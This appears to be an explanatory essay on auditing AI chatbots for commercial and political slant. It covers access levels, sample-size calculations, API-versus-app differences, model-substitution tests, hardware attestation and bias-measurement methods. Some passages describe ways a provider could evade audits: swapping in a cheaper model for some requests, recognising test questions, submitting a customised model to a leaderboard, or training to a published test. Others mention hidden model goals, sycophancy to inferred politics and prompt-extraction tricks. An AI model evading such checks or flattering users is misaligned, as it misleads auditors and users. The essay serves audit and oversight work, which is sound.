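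Researchers who study audits disagree about how much access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives evidence about the actual system. The same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices. When the social media company X published the structure of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user didn't follow. But without the weights, they couldn't tell precisely how the system would behave. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which shows how that particular car performs even if nobody opens the bonnet. Black-box testing is also cheap and protects trade secrets, and auditors can reuse the same test when a developer changes the model.

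Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A finite number of questions can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions, and the auditor can't test the system's parts separately. If a filter removes brand names from the final answer, for example, the auditor won't see that the underlying model is slanted. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model why it recommended something isn't a reliable check either, because the explanations that language models give tend not to match how they reached the answer. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

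The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and they cite Casper and colleagues on how deeper access can help to explain and fix a fault. Casper and colleagues agree that questioning a system is useful. They disagree about how far beyond questioning an audit should normally go. Cen and Alur think that auditors often don't need access to the whole training process, and that what they need beyond questioning should depend on the claim being tested. That seems right for advertising. To find out whether ads affect a system's answers, an auditor has to compare real answers with and without ads, because documents can't replace that comparison. Finding out what OpenAI rewarded in training would require evidence beyond the answers themselves.

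Later work has concentrated on what deeper access allows and how to provide it safely. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) matches individual techniques to the access they require. One of these, concept erasure, removes a chosen feature from a model's internal activity. This could help an auditor who finds that a model represents users' politics internally but doesn't know whether this affects its answers. If erasing that information changes the answers, the model was probably using it.

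Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. That has changed quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out arrangements, including a secure on-site environment, for four outside organisations to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Assessors with similar access could also examine the company's claims about ads.

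### How many tests an auditor needs

Suppose a system steers users in a share *p* of conversations. One randomly chosen test conversation misses the steering with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when *p* is small the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The auditor therefore needs roughly 3/*p* tests. That is 300 if the system steers in one conversation in 100, and 30,000 if it steers in one in 10,000. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 10,000 would affect 100,000 of them every week.

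This assumes that the auditor recognises steering whenever it appears. If the person or program marking the answers catches only half the cases, the auditor needs twice as many tests.

A different sum applies when the steering is common but slight. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain meal kit in 50% of answers on ad-free accounts and in 52% on accounts with ads. No single answer looks suspicious, and both percentages will wobble by chance. With *n* answers from each group, the typical size of the wobble in the difference between them, called the standard error, is

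√[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ *n*] = √(0.4996 ÷ *n*)

By convention, auditors report a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. They also want a good chance of noticing a real difference, usually 80%, which statisticians call the power of the test. This adds another 0.84 standard errors. The true difference of 0.02 therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

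*n* = 2.8² × 0.4996 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The auditor needs about 9,800 answers from each group, or 19,600 in all. Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number, so detecting a one-point shift takes about 39,000 answers per group, while 390 would be enough for a shift from 50% to 60%. An auditor who instead presumes that the groups differ by at least two points, and wants to show that the difference is smaller, needs about 10,700 answers per group if there is truly no difference.

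These figures depend on every answer being independent, which is rarely quite true. Asking one question 9,800 times measures the response to that question very precisely but reveals almost nothing about other questions. Answers from the same account may also resemble each other, because ChatGPT can draw on the account's history. Using many accounts and wordings helps, but costs more.

Testing many brands makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests 20 brands separately at the 5% level and ChatGPT favours none of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The auditor should name the main comparison in advance or demand stronger evidence for each brand.

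Deeper access can reduce some of this work. Casper and colleagues call access grey-box when a developer reveals some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. An auditor could then ask for a one-word recommendation and read off the probability of each brand instead of estimating it from thousands of answers. The auditor would still need to ask a wide range of questions.

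### Situations that nobody samples

In the formula for rare steering, *p* is the share of the auditor's test conversations in which steering would occur, which may differ greatly from the share in real use. Suppose a chatbot steers only people who write in Spanish and have discussed money worries in earlier chats. If the auditor tests only new accounts in English, *p* is zero, and the chance of missing the steering is 1 however many test conversations (*n*) there are.

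The 30,000-test figure therefore depends on drawing test conversations at random from real ones. Outsiders can't do that for ChatGPT, because only OpenAI holds the full set. They can vary the language, location, topic and account history, but they have to guess which of these matter. An auditor who reports 30,000 clean tests should state what was varied, since the result applies only to conversations like the ones tested. Detecting behaviour that appears only after an unusual trigger calls for other methods, which search for the trigger or examine the model's internal workings.

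### What common claims require

Anthropic promises that advertisers won't influence Claude's responses and that Claude won't include product placements nobody asked for, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Auditors can't test this by comparing accounts with and without ads, as they can with OpenAI, because Claude conversations carry no ads. They could look for brands that Claude recommends more often than other chatbots do, but training on different text could also explain the difference. To confirm the promise, they would need to see Anthropic's commercial agreements, its instructions to Claude and its training records.

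| Developer's claim | What the auditor would examine | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Ads are visibly separate from answers | Screenshots from many accounts, and a study of whether users notice the difference | Black-box |
| Answers are the same with and without ads | The same questions on randomly assigned accounts, with about 9,800 answers per group to detect a two-point shift | Black-box |
| The model can't see the ads | Logs of everything the model receives; asking it about an ad can only disprove the claim | Outside-the-box |
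| No instruction favours advertisers | System prompts, the code that assembles the model's input, and logs | Outside-the-box |
| Training never rewarded favouring advertisers | Reward data, rating guidelines and the reasons for choosing each version | Outside-the-box |
| The developer doesn't optimise for time spent | The targets and experiments behind changes to the model and the product | Outside-the-box |
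| The chatbot contains no paid product placements | Conversations to find suspicious cases, then contracts and payments | Black-box to raise suspicion, outside-the-box to confirm |
| The model doesn't flatter users according to their politics | Matched conversations, then tests of whether the model registers users' politics and acts on them | Black-box to find flattery, white-box for stronger evidence that there is none |
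| The model has no hidden goal, such as promoting one company | Internal activity, training data and a search for triggers | White-box and outside-the-box, and even these can't rule it out |

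## Checking that the system tested is the one people use

Auditors often question a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions much faster than a person could type them into a chat window. But most people use the app or the website, where the model may behave differently, so an accurate audit of the API may not describe what users experience.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with its API on one kind of harmful influence, encouraging people's delusions. The researchers had another model play a user with conspiratorial or manic ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the website and half through API versions that OpenAI provides specifically for studying the chat models. With GPT-4o, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the website, and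 the website suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. So auditors can't correct their API results by assuming that the website is always safer.

Ordinary test scores also differ between the API and the chatbot interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

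When auditors check an answer for commercial slant, its sources matter as much as its accuracy. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that ChatGPT showed manufacturers' sites such as nvidia.com more often through the API, and technology publishers such as Tom's Guide more often in the app. An auditor who used only the API could therefore overstate how much the ChatGPT app relies on what manufacturers say about themselves.

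Part of the difference may come from the app's system prompt, which ordinary API requests leave out. Wang and colleagues added copies of these prompts found online to their API requests and varied the API's settings for randomness and reasoning, but neither reliably closed the gap. The copies may be incomplete or out of date, and the app may include filters that outsiders can't see. Auditors should therefore test the app itself if they want to make claims about it.

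### Changes over time and between users

Even then, the company can change the app at any time. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API version two months apart, its behaviour completely reversed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints (addresses where a company offers a particular model) and found lasting changes in eight of them within 23 days. In one case, the provider's public log confirmed that it had started sending requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Some changes are accidental. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

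Companies also run split tests, in which a random share of users gets a different version of the product. Suppose a company tries out a pushier chatbot on 5% of accounts. An auditor with five accounts has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of having none in the test group, however many questions they ask from each account. They would need 59 accounts for a 95% chance of having at least one in the group. The calculation is the same as for rare steering, except that *n* is the number of accounts instead of conversations. Wang and colleagues used five ChatGPT accounts and three each for Claude and Gemini, and acknowledge that they can't rule out split tests.

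Personalisation is harder to deal with, because removing it also removes something the auditor may want to study. The Stanford team switched off memory and asked each question in a fresh chat. This made the answers comparable, but it also made the test accounts unlike those of people who have confided in a chatbot for years. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot adapts its sales pitch to each user needs test accounts with realistic histories.

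Sometimes a service doesn't run the model it advertises. Unofficial resellers offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at a discount, or in countries where the developers don't sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used. They checked 24 endpoints at three of the services, and at 11 of them the answers didn't match the advertised model. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. A researcher who studied manipulation through one of these services could blame Google for what another company's model did.

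### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

A developer can also have one version of a model tested and release another. When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised that the Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The launch text attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version that anyone could download. In April 2025 LMArena announced that the version it had ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both statements quoted in Willison, 2025).

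LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, according to The Decoder (2025), the customised version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) reported that when LMArena ranked the ordinary version, it came 32nd, below several older models.

Meta hadn't completely hidden the difference, since the name on the leaderboard included "Experimental". The rules also didn't specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. But readers weren't told that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. LMArena tightened its rules. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according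 to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

The customised version that Meta gave LMArena was better at pleasing voters than the ordinary version. In a manipulation audit, a developer would have the opposite incentive, to submit a restrained version and release a pushier one. Outsiders could measure the difference between Meta's two versions because the company had published the weights of the ordinary one, so LMArena could rank it separately. If the model had been proprietary, LMArena could have tested only what Meta chose to give it.

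### How to test a model's identity

A model normally picks each word at random, using probabilities that depend on its weights. If an auditor asks two different models the same question many times, they will get two different mixtures of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a statistical test on this. Suppose a company says that it is serving one of Meta's published Llama models. The auditor would proceed as follows:

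1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue them.
2. Collect a reference sample by running Meta's published weights on a trusted computer. Ten continuations per prompt make 250.
3. Collect a sample of the same size from the company's service, with the same settings.
4. Measure the distance between the two samples, based on how often two continuations of the same prompt have the same word in the same position.
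5. Find out how large a distance chance could produce. The auditor shuffles the two samples together, deals them into two new groups, measures the distance again, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times.
6. Flag the service if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one. An honest service then has about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The distance in step 4 is

*D* = *R* + *S* − 2*B*

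where *R* is the average match between two continuations from the reference, *S* is the average match between two from the service, and *B* is the average match between one from each. If both samples come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and *D* is close to zero. Suppose instead that *R* and *S* are both 30% and *B* is 26%. Then *D* is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.52 = 0.08. If only 12 of the 1,000 shuffles produce a distance of 0.08 or more, the auditor flags the service.

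Two common changes to a model are quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical mark in the model's text. With ten samples per prompt, the test detected these changes 77.4% of the time in the median case. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but missed swaps between some pairs of Llama models about a quarter of the time.

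In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so chance alone should have produced fewer than one flag. The 11 services didn't necessarily cheat, because a company that quantises a model to save money, or makes a mistake in its software, will also fail a test of whether two distributions are exactly the same.

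### How a dishonest company could pass

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a company could substitute a cheaper model without being detected. The simplest method is to use the cheaper model for only some requests. When a quantised model supplied 20% of the answers, the test from Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

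Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, since a system prompt can tell it to give another model's name. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but when Cai and colleagues used it to separate quantised models from the originals, it was right about half the time, no better than chance. The strongest evidence came from the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which change noticeably even with quantisation. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and the company can stop providing the probabilities.

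An auditor who treats every difference between an API's answers and those of a reference copy of the model as cheating will accuse many honest companies. Even with randomness switched off, the answers that Cai and colleagues got from API services never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for both problems. An honest company's choice of settings tends to shift all the answers together, whereas an occasional substitute model leaves a few answers that look odd on their own. The auditor therefore calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. The auditor flags a count that is unusually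 high compared with those from the same procedure run on the real model under many legitimate settings.

When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, this test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings, using 200 requests. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on the 26 ordinary endpoints that served the claimed model. An adapted version of the older test by Gao and colleagues, calibrated on the same legitimate settings, detected none of the substitution. But the new test failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT.

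*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's official API as the reference for proprietary models. The auditor asks a model five questions, 50 times each, that require it to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, then compares the tallies with those from the official API. Models have strong habits in such choices, and tend to favour particular numbers even when told to choose at random. For the four models with reported costs, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents. However, a reseller could learn to recognise the questions. The test also can't distinguish a changed system prompt from a changed model, so it can flag a reseller that is serving the right model.

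These methods work better against resellers than against developers. If a developer quietly changes the model behind its official API, the reference changes too. An auditor can still compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts where two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely next word. With randomness at the minimum, a tiny change in the weights is enough to break the tie, so an auditor who used to see both words will see only one. Hourly checks cost about 50 cents a year per endpoint.

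Ordinary chat apps have no setting for randomness, so this exact method won't work on them. But an auditor could ask the app questions like those Miao and colleagues used, at the beginning and end of a study. If the tallies differ, the system probably changed during the study, and the auditor should repeat the tests for harmful influence, because the tallies don't show whether the new version is more manipulative.

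### Grok's published prompts

Some companies publish their instructions, which might make some of this guesswork unnecessary. The best-known example is xAI, which did so after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot it runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and Grok was answering normally again after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

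xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which had directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. In the statement, which VentureBeat quoted, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to let the public comment on every change. It also promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok around the clock, because whoever changed the prompt had got around the existing review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. xAI had used a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored certain sources. It didn't explain how someone could make such a change without anyone at the company noticing at first.

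Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI hadn't said whether the May change was responsible, though the company later blamed the change for this too. Outsiders couldn't check that explanation using the prompts xAI published afterwards, because they would have needed to see the altered prompt.

Because xAI published Grok's instructions, journalists and researchers could read, for example, that it told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", as Techyes reported. GitHub's dated record of changes also let them see when xAI revised the published text. A researcher with access to Grok's API could ask the same contested questions with and without a particular instruction. That would show how the instruction affects the answers, provided that Grok on X is using it.

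Outsiders have no sure way to confirm that Grok's published prompt is the one in use. They can try to trick Grok into repeating its prompt, as people have done with other chatbots, and compare the result with the published version. A difference is a reason to investigate, although the model may have made something up. Even if the texts match, the live prompt could still contain an extra instruction not to reveal part of it.

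Another option is to check whether Grok's replies fit the published prompt. If the prompt limits replies to three sentences but Grok regularly writes ten, either Grok is ignoring the instruction or xAI isn't using that prompt. Even if Grok's behaviour fits every published instruction, xAI may be using others it hasn't published. An auditor could also give the API model the published prompt and compare its answers with those on X. But Wang and colleagues found a gap between APIs and apps, so a difference would be hard to interpret.

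A public repository holds a copy of the prompt, and someone who secretly changes the live version has no reason to update that copy. Checking GitHub might therefore not have exposed the May incident. Users caught it because Grok's replies mentioned South Africa when nobody had asked about it. They might never have noticed an instruction to describe one politician slightly more warmly.

Publishing prompts is still useful. It exposes the instructions that the company openly stands behind, and if an employee or leaked document later revealed a different live prompt, that would show the company had misled the public. It protects much less against a rogue employee, or against a company willing to publish a false prompt.

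### X's published feed code

X has made similar promises about the system that chooses which posts people see. In March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, Elon Musk released parts of its ranking code. Critics objected that the release lacked the data needed to understand the code, as Robison (2023) reported in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*. The company later made many changes to the live system without updating the public version, according to Brave New Coin (2026).

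According to PPC Land (2026), X released new code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, and Musk promised a new release every four weeks. PPC Land also reported that the new system replaces hand-written rules with a model based on Grok. This makes the code less revealing. Anyone who reads a hand-written formula can spot a rule that gives emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, as Facebook's once did. In a system that learns what to promote, a preference like that would be in the model's learned parameters rather than the code. Researchers told Engadget that the release doesn't give them the kind of transparency they need to understand how X works now (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

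To check whether X uses the code it published, an auditor would have to run that code and compare its ranking with the feeds of real users who agreed to share them. The auditor would need the current weights and all the data X has about those users and the available posts. If any of this were missing, a mismatch could mean either that the published code is out of date or only that the auditor's data is incomplete.

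### Proof that a stated model produced an answer

Technical methods such as hardware attestation could replace some of this detective work, if companies agreed to use them. The company runs its model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that protects the software and data inside from tampering. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software or the weights, and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. A user's device can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with one that the company or an auditor has published.

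This protection slows a model down modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected model's overall output was less than 3% slower, and the wait for the first word rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, the model was about 15% slower. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company. Outsiders also need to be able to inspect the software around the model, because a fingerprint of secret software doesn't reveal what it does.

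Without publishing its weights, the developer could let auditors test a model under controlled conditions and publish the fingerprint of the version they tested. Users' apps could then check that the same version was answering them. In the Llama 4 case, a fingerprint would have shown at once that the version on the leaderboard wasn't the one people could download. If the fingerprint also covered the system prompt, it could show whether a published prompt was in use. But it wouldn't reveal an advertisement that the company added to a user's question before passing the question to the protected part of the chip.

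Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics instead of special hardware. The company publishes a fingerprint of its weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes per prediction for a small image-recognition model. A language model makes a new prediction for every word or part of a word, so a 200-word answer needs at least 200 predictions. Researchers have since developed proof systems for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still considered the extra computing substantial for large ones.

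Neither method can show that a model is harmless. If a developer has trained a chatbot to push one brand of meal kit, every sales pitch could still come with a valid proof that the stated model produced it. An auditor who had found the bias could use the proof only to confirm that users were getting the model the auditor had tested.

Hardware attestation is the closer of the two to routine use. NVIDIA supports it on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, so companies can offer it without waiting for new technology, but they still have to choose to. When Zhang and colleagues audited resellers, they had to infer from the answers which model was running.

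## Testing answers for political and commercial slant

An auditor who knows which system is answering can test whether its answers favour a party or a product. One answer rarely shows this, because a chatbot's criticism of a senator may be accurate. Auditors therefore look for cases that deserve equal treatment and check whether the system treats them equally.

### Paired prompts

The basic method is to send two prompts that are identical except for the party, country or brand they name. An auditor could describe a laptop, call it a Dell in one prompt and a Lenovo in the other, and ask whether it is worth buying. If the chatbot recommends the Dell in 70% of answers and the Lenovo in 50%, the difference is due to either the brand name or chance. A preference caused by the brand name may still reflect a real difference between the companies, such as better repair service.

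Politicians are harder to swap because they have different records. Many political tests instead pair a request for the best case for a policy with a request for the best case against it. Anthropic published a set of such pairs in 2025, covering 60 broad categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

A chatbot may also adjust its answers to clues about who is asking. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a paper on bias about international conflicts, cites *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, whose title describes the problem. If a chatbot tells people what they seem to want to hear, questions that sound like a left-leaning academic's may get left-leaning answers. Auditors can check for this by asking the same questions while posing as users with different politics.

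### Simulated accounts

Researchers use sock-puppet audits to find slant that depends on who the user is. They set up simulated accounts to see what a system shows different kinds of people.

The difficulty is that people who differ in age or politics also behave differently. If an older user gets different content, the system may be reacting to the user's age or to what the user clicked on. Scripted accounts often have the same problem, because researchers write a different script for each type of user. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separate the two. They give an AI agent a fixed persona, which determines how it reacts to each post, and run copies of it on accounts that differ in one visible detail. The effect of appearing older is then

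*E*(*Y* | older, same persona) − *E*(*Y* | younger, same persona)

where *Y* is the outcome being measured, such as the share of political posts in the feed, and *E* is its average across accounts.

They ran this design on X in November 2024 with 1,120 accounts, 80 for each of 14 personas. Averaged across all personas, changing an account's age, gender or location made almost no difference. Within single personas, significant effects appeared about twice as often as chance would produce, some in opposite directions. About half of those effects are therefore probably false alarms, but an audit that reported only the average would have missed the real ones. An auditor could apply the design to a chatbot by holding the same conversations from accounts that state different ages or incomes.

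### Repeating the question

The auditor then has to repeat the comparison enough times to rule out chance, and will usually learn more by varying the wording of the prompt than by repeating one version. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured the political position of passages that models wrote on request. It found that 88% of the variation was between passages by the same model, on the same topic and in the same language. The paper attributes this to the wording of the prompts, since the figure didn't change when the models' randomness was switched off.

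The researchers collected ten neutral passages for each combination of model, language and topic. This was enough to compare languages and topics across all the models, where the two halves of the data agreed closely (a correlation of 0.93), but not to measure reliably one model's position on a topic in one language, such as immigration in Greek, where the correlation was only 0.40.

### Marking the answers

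People can mark a few hundred answers, but auditors with thousands usually have another model do it, known as a judge. Its mistakes can swamp the result. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 answers are slanted, and that the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags 90 answers correctly and 495 wrongly, so the auditor would report a rate of almost 6%. If people have marked a random sample, the auditor can estimate both error rates and correct the figure:

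true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), which is 1%.

Judges do worse when the marking calls for interpretation, as marking for political slant often will. *Just Ask for a Table* cites a survey in which the best judge's agreement with people, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about 0.65 to 0.70 on factual matters and below 0.20 on more interpretive ones.

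Small technical choices can distort results even more. In the same paper, Maier and colleagues describe their first attempt to repeat an experiment on sponsored recommendations. They had limited the judge to 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and it used them all on reasoning before it reached a verdict. The measured share of answers favouring the sponsor was 4.7%, while the original experiment implied about 65%. In another test, the judge received the model's private reasoning along with its answer. The reasoning mentioned sponsors, so the judge marked the sponsorship as disclosed, although the user would never have seen that text. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original.

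Keyword searches avoid these faults but can count a warning as a promotion. To test whether models promote payday lenders to people in financial trouble, Maier and colleagues counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it advised against these loans. By this count, two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in 200 replies out of 200. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but 30 is too few to show that. Even if all 30 were marked correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

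### What counts as neutral

To test for slant, an auditor has to decide what an unslanted answer would look like. In product experiments, researchers can avoid most of the dispute over this baseline by choosing the sponsors at random. Sponsored products should then do no better on average than the others unless the answers are slanted. An outsider studying real advertisers can't choose the sponsors, so a meal-kit company that comes up often may do so simply because its meals are good.

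Tests for political slant that use paired prompts, one for each side of an issue, usually count equal help as neutral. This makes sense when users ask for a speech or an essay. It makes less sense for factual questions, since a chatbot that gave equal weight to both sides on whether humans are warming the climate would mislead people. Some requests involve both persuasion and facts. If a chatbot adds more warnings to an essay against climate policy than to one in favour, it may be slanted, or it may be correcting a factual error in the argument it was asked to make.

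Public opinion is another possible standard. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in the United States. But the auditor has to choose whose opinion to use, and American opinion is an odd standard for a user in Bangkok. Other researchers give models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this brings in the questionnaire's own assumptions and Western framing. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model's measured position can also depend on whether the test uses multiple-choice answers, ordinary chat or chat with reasoning.

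No experiment can show which standard of neutrality is right. Two auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same answers because they define neutrality differently, so auditors should state their definition before giving a score.

### The language of the question

Amayuelas and colleagues try to avoid imposing a definition by letting each model set its own scale. For each topic and language, their procedure has four steps:

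1. The model writes ten passages for a position, such as support for environmental policies, ten against it, and ten in response to neutral requests.
2. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A small program learns from these numbers to tell the passages for the position from those against it.
4. The program scores the neutral passages between −1 (against) and +1 (for). Their average is the model's "neutral point".

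In a study published in November 2026, they did this for 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, which produced about 74,000 passages. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic for 26% and the choice of model for only 12%. A model's neutral point on immigration, for example, may therefore differ between Thai and English.

The systematic part was only 12% of the total variation, however, because the wording of individual prompts mattered so much. Language therefore explains about 7.5% of all the variation, five times as much as the choice of model, which explains about 1.5%. Someone reading a single answer would still learn little about the effect of either.

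No language leaned the same way on every topic. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together, or in reverse order, on another. The models varied in similar ways, so the average of ten gave a fair prediction of how the eleventh would vary by language and topic (correlation 0.61). An English-only audit would miss this pattern, and a user couldn't escape it by switching chatbots.

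Some of the effect may come from translation, because every model received the same translated prompts. To gauge how much, the researchers replaced one word in a prompt with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding". This moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. To explain the whole result, a poor translation would have to shift the neutral point considerably more than a synonym does, though the study can't rule that out. The scores agreed only moderately with human raters on individual passages (0.34, against 0.64 between raters), but agreed better on topic averages.

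A more basic limit is that the model wrote both ends of the scale, so the measure shows whether its middle position moves but not whether that position is fair. If the model always writes a weak case against immigration, its neutral passages could fall exactly halfway between the two ends and still be unfair to one side.

### Developers' tests and outside tests

To test fairness more directly, the same researchers applied Anthropic's even-handedness procedure to the passages for and against each position. A judge read 12,318 pairs and found that the model had helped one side more in 14.5% of them. The share rose to between 25% and 40% on gender, immigration and climate change. Unequal help favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. All 11 models leaned this way, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Models also refused to argue the opposing side almost three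 times as often as the supporting side, although three of the 11 accounted for most of those refusals.

The overall rate of uneven pairs depends heavily on the judge. When three judges from different developers marked the same pairs, the share they called uneven ranged from 2.8% to 14.1%. They agreed on which topics were worst and which side benefited, so those findings are better established than the rate. Nobody had checked the judges' verdicts against human ratings of the same pairs.

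A developer that chooses its own judge could therefore change its published failure rate fivefold without changing its model. OpenAI has published its own evaluation, *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, but its scores can't be compared directly with those from Anthropic's. Anthropic at least made its procedure public, so outsiders could repeat it with different judges and in 15 languages besides English.

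Publishing a test also lets developers train for it. For *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, researchers wrote 3,240 new prompt pairs in Anthropic's 60 categories and nine task types to try to make a model more even-handed. This is a sensible way to reduce slant, but a model trained this way may do well on those categories without improving on others, so outside auditors should add their own topics and languages.

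### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

Research on commercial slant in ChatGPT has begun with its ads. In August 2026 Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a sock-puppet audit. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and races, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

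Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. If the pattern holds across the whole range, an account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have about 36% of the odds (0.98⁵⁰). The researchers found no significant effect of race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive. They also couldn't tell why ads varied with income. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, OpenAI's system may have assigned the accounts different values, or the accounts' conversations may have differed.

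The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, which supports one part of OpenAI's promise about advertising. But the researchers didn't compare recommendations on accounts with and without ads, so the audit didn't test whether the answers favoured advertisers.

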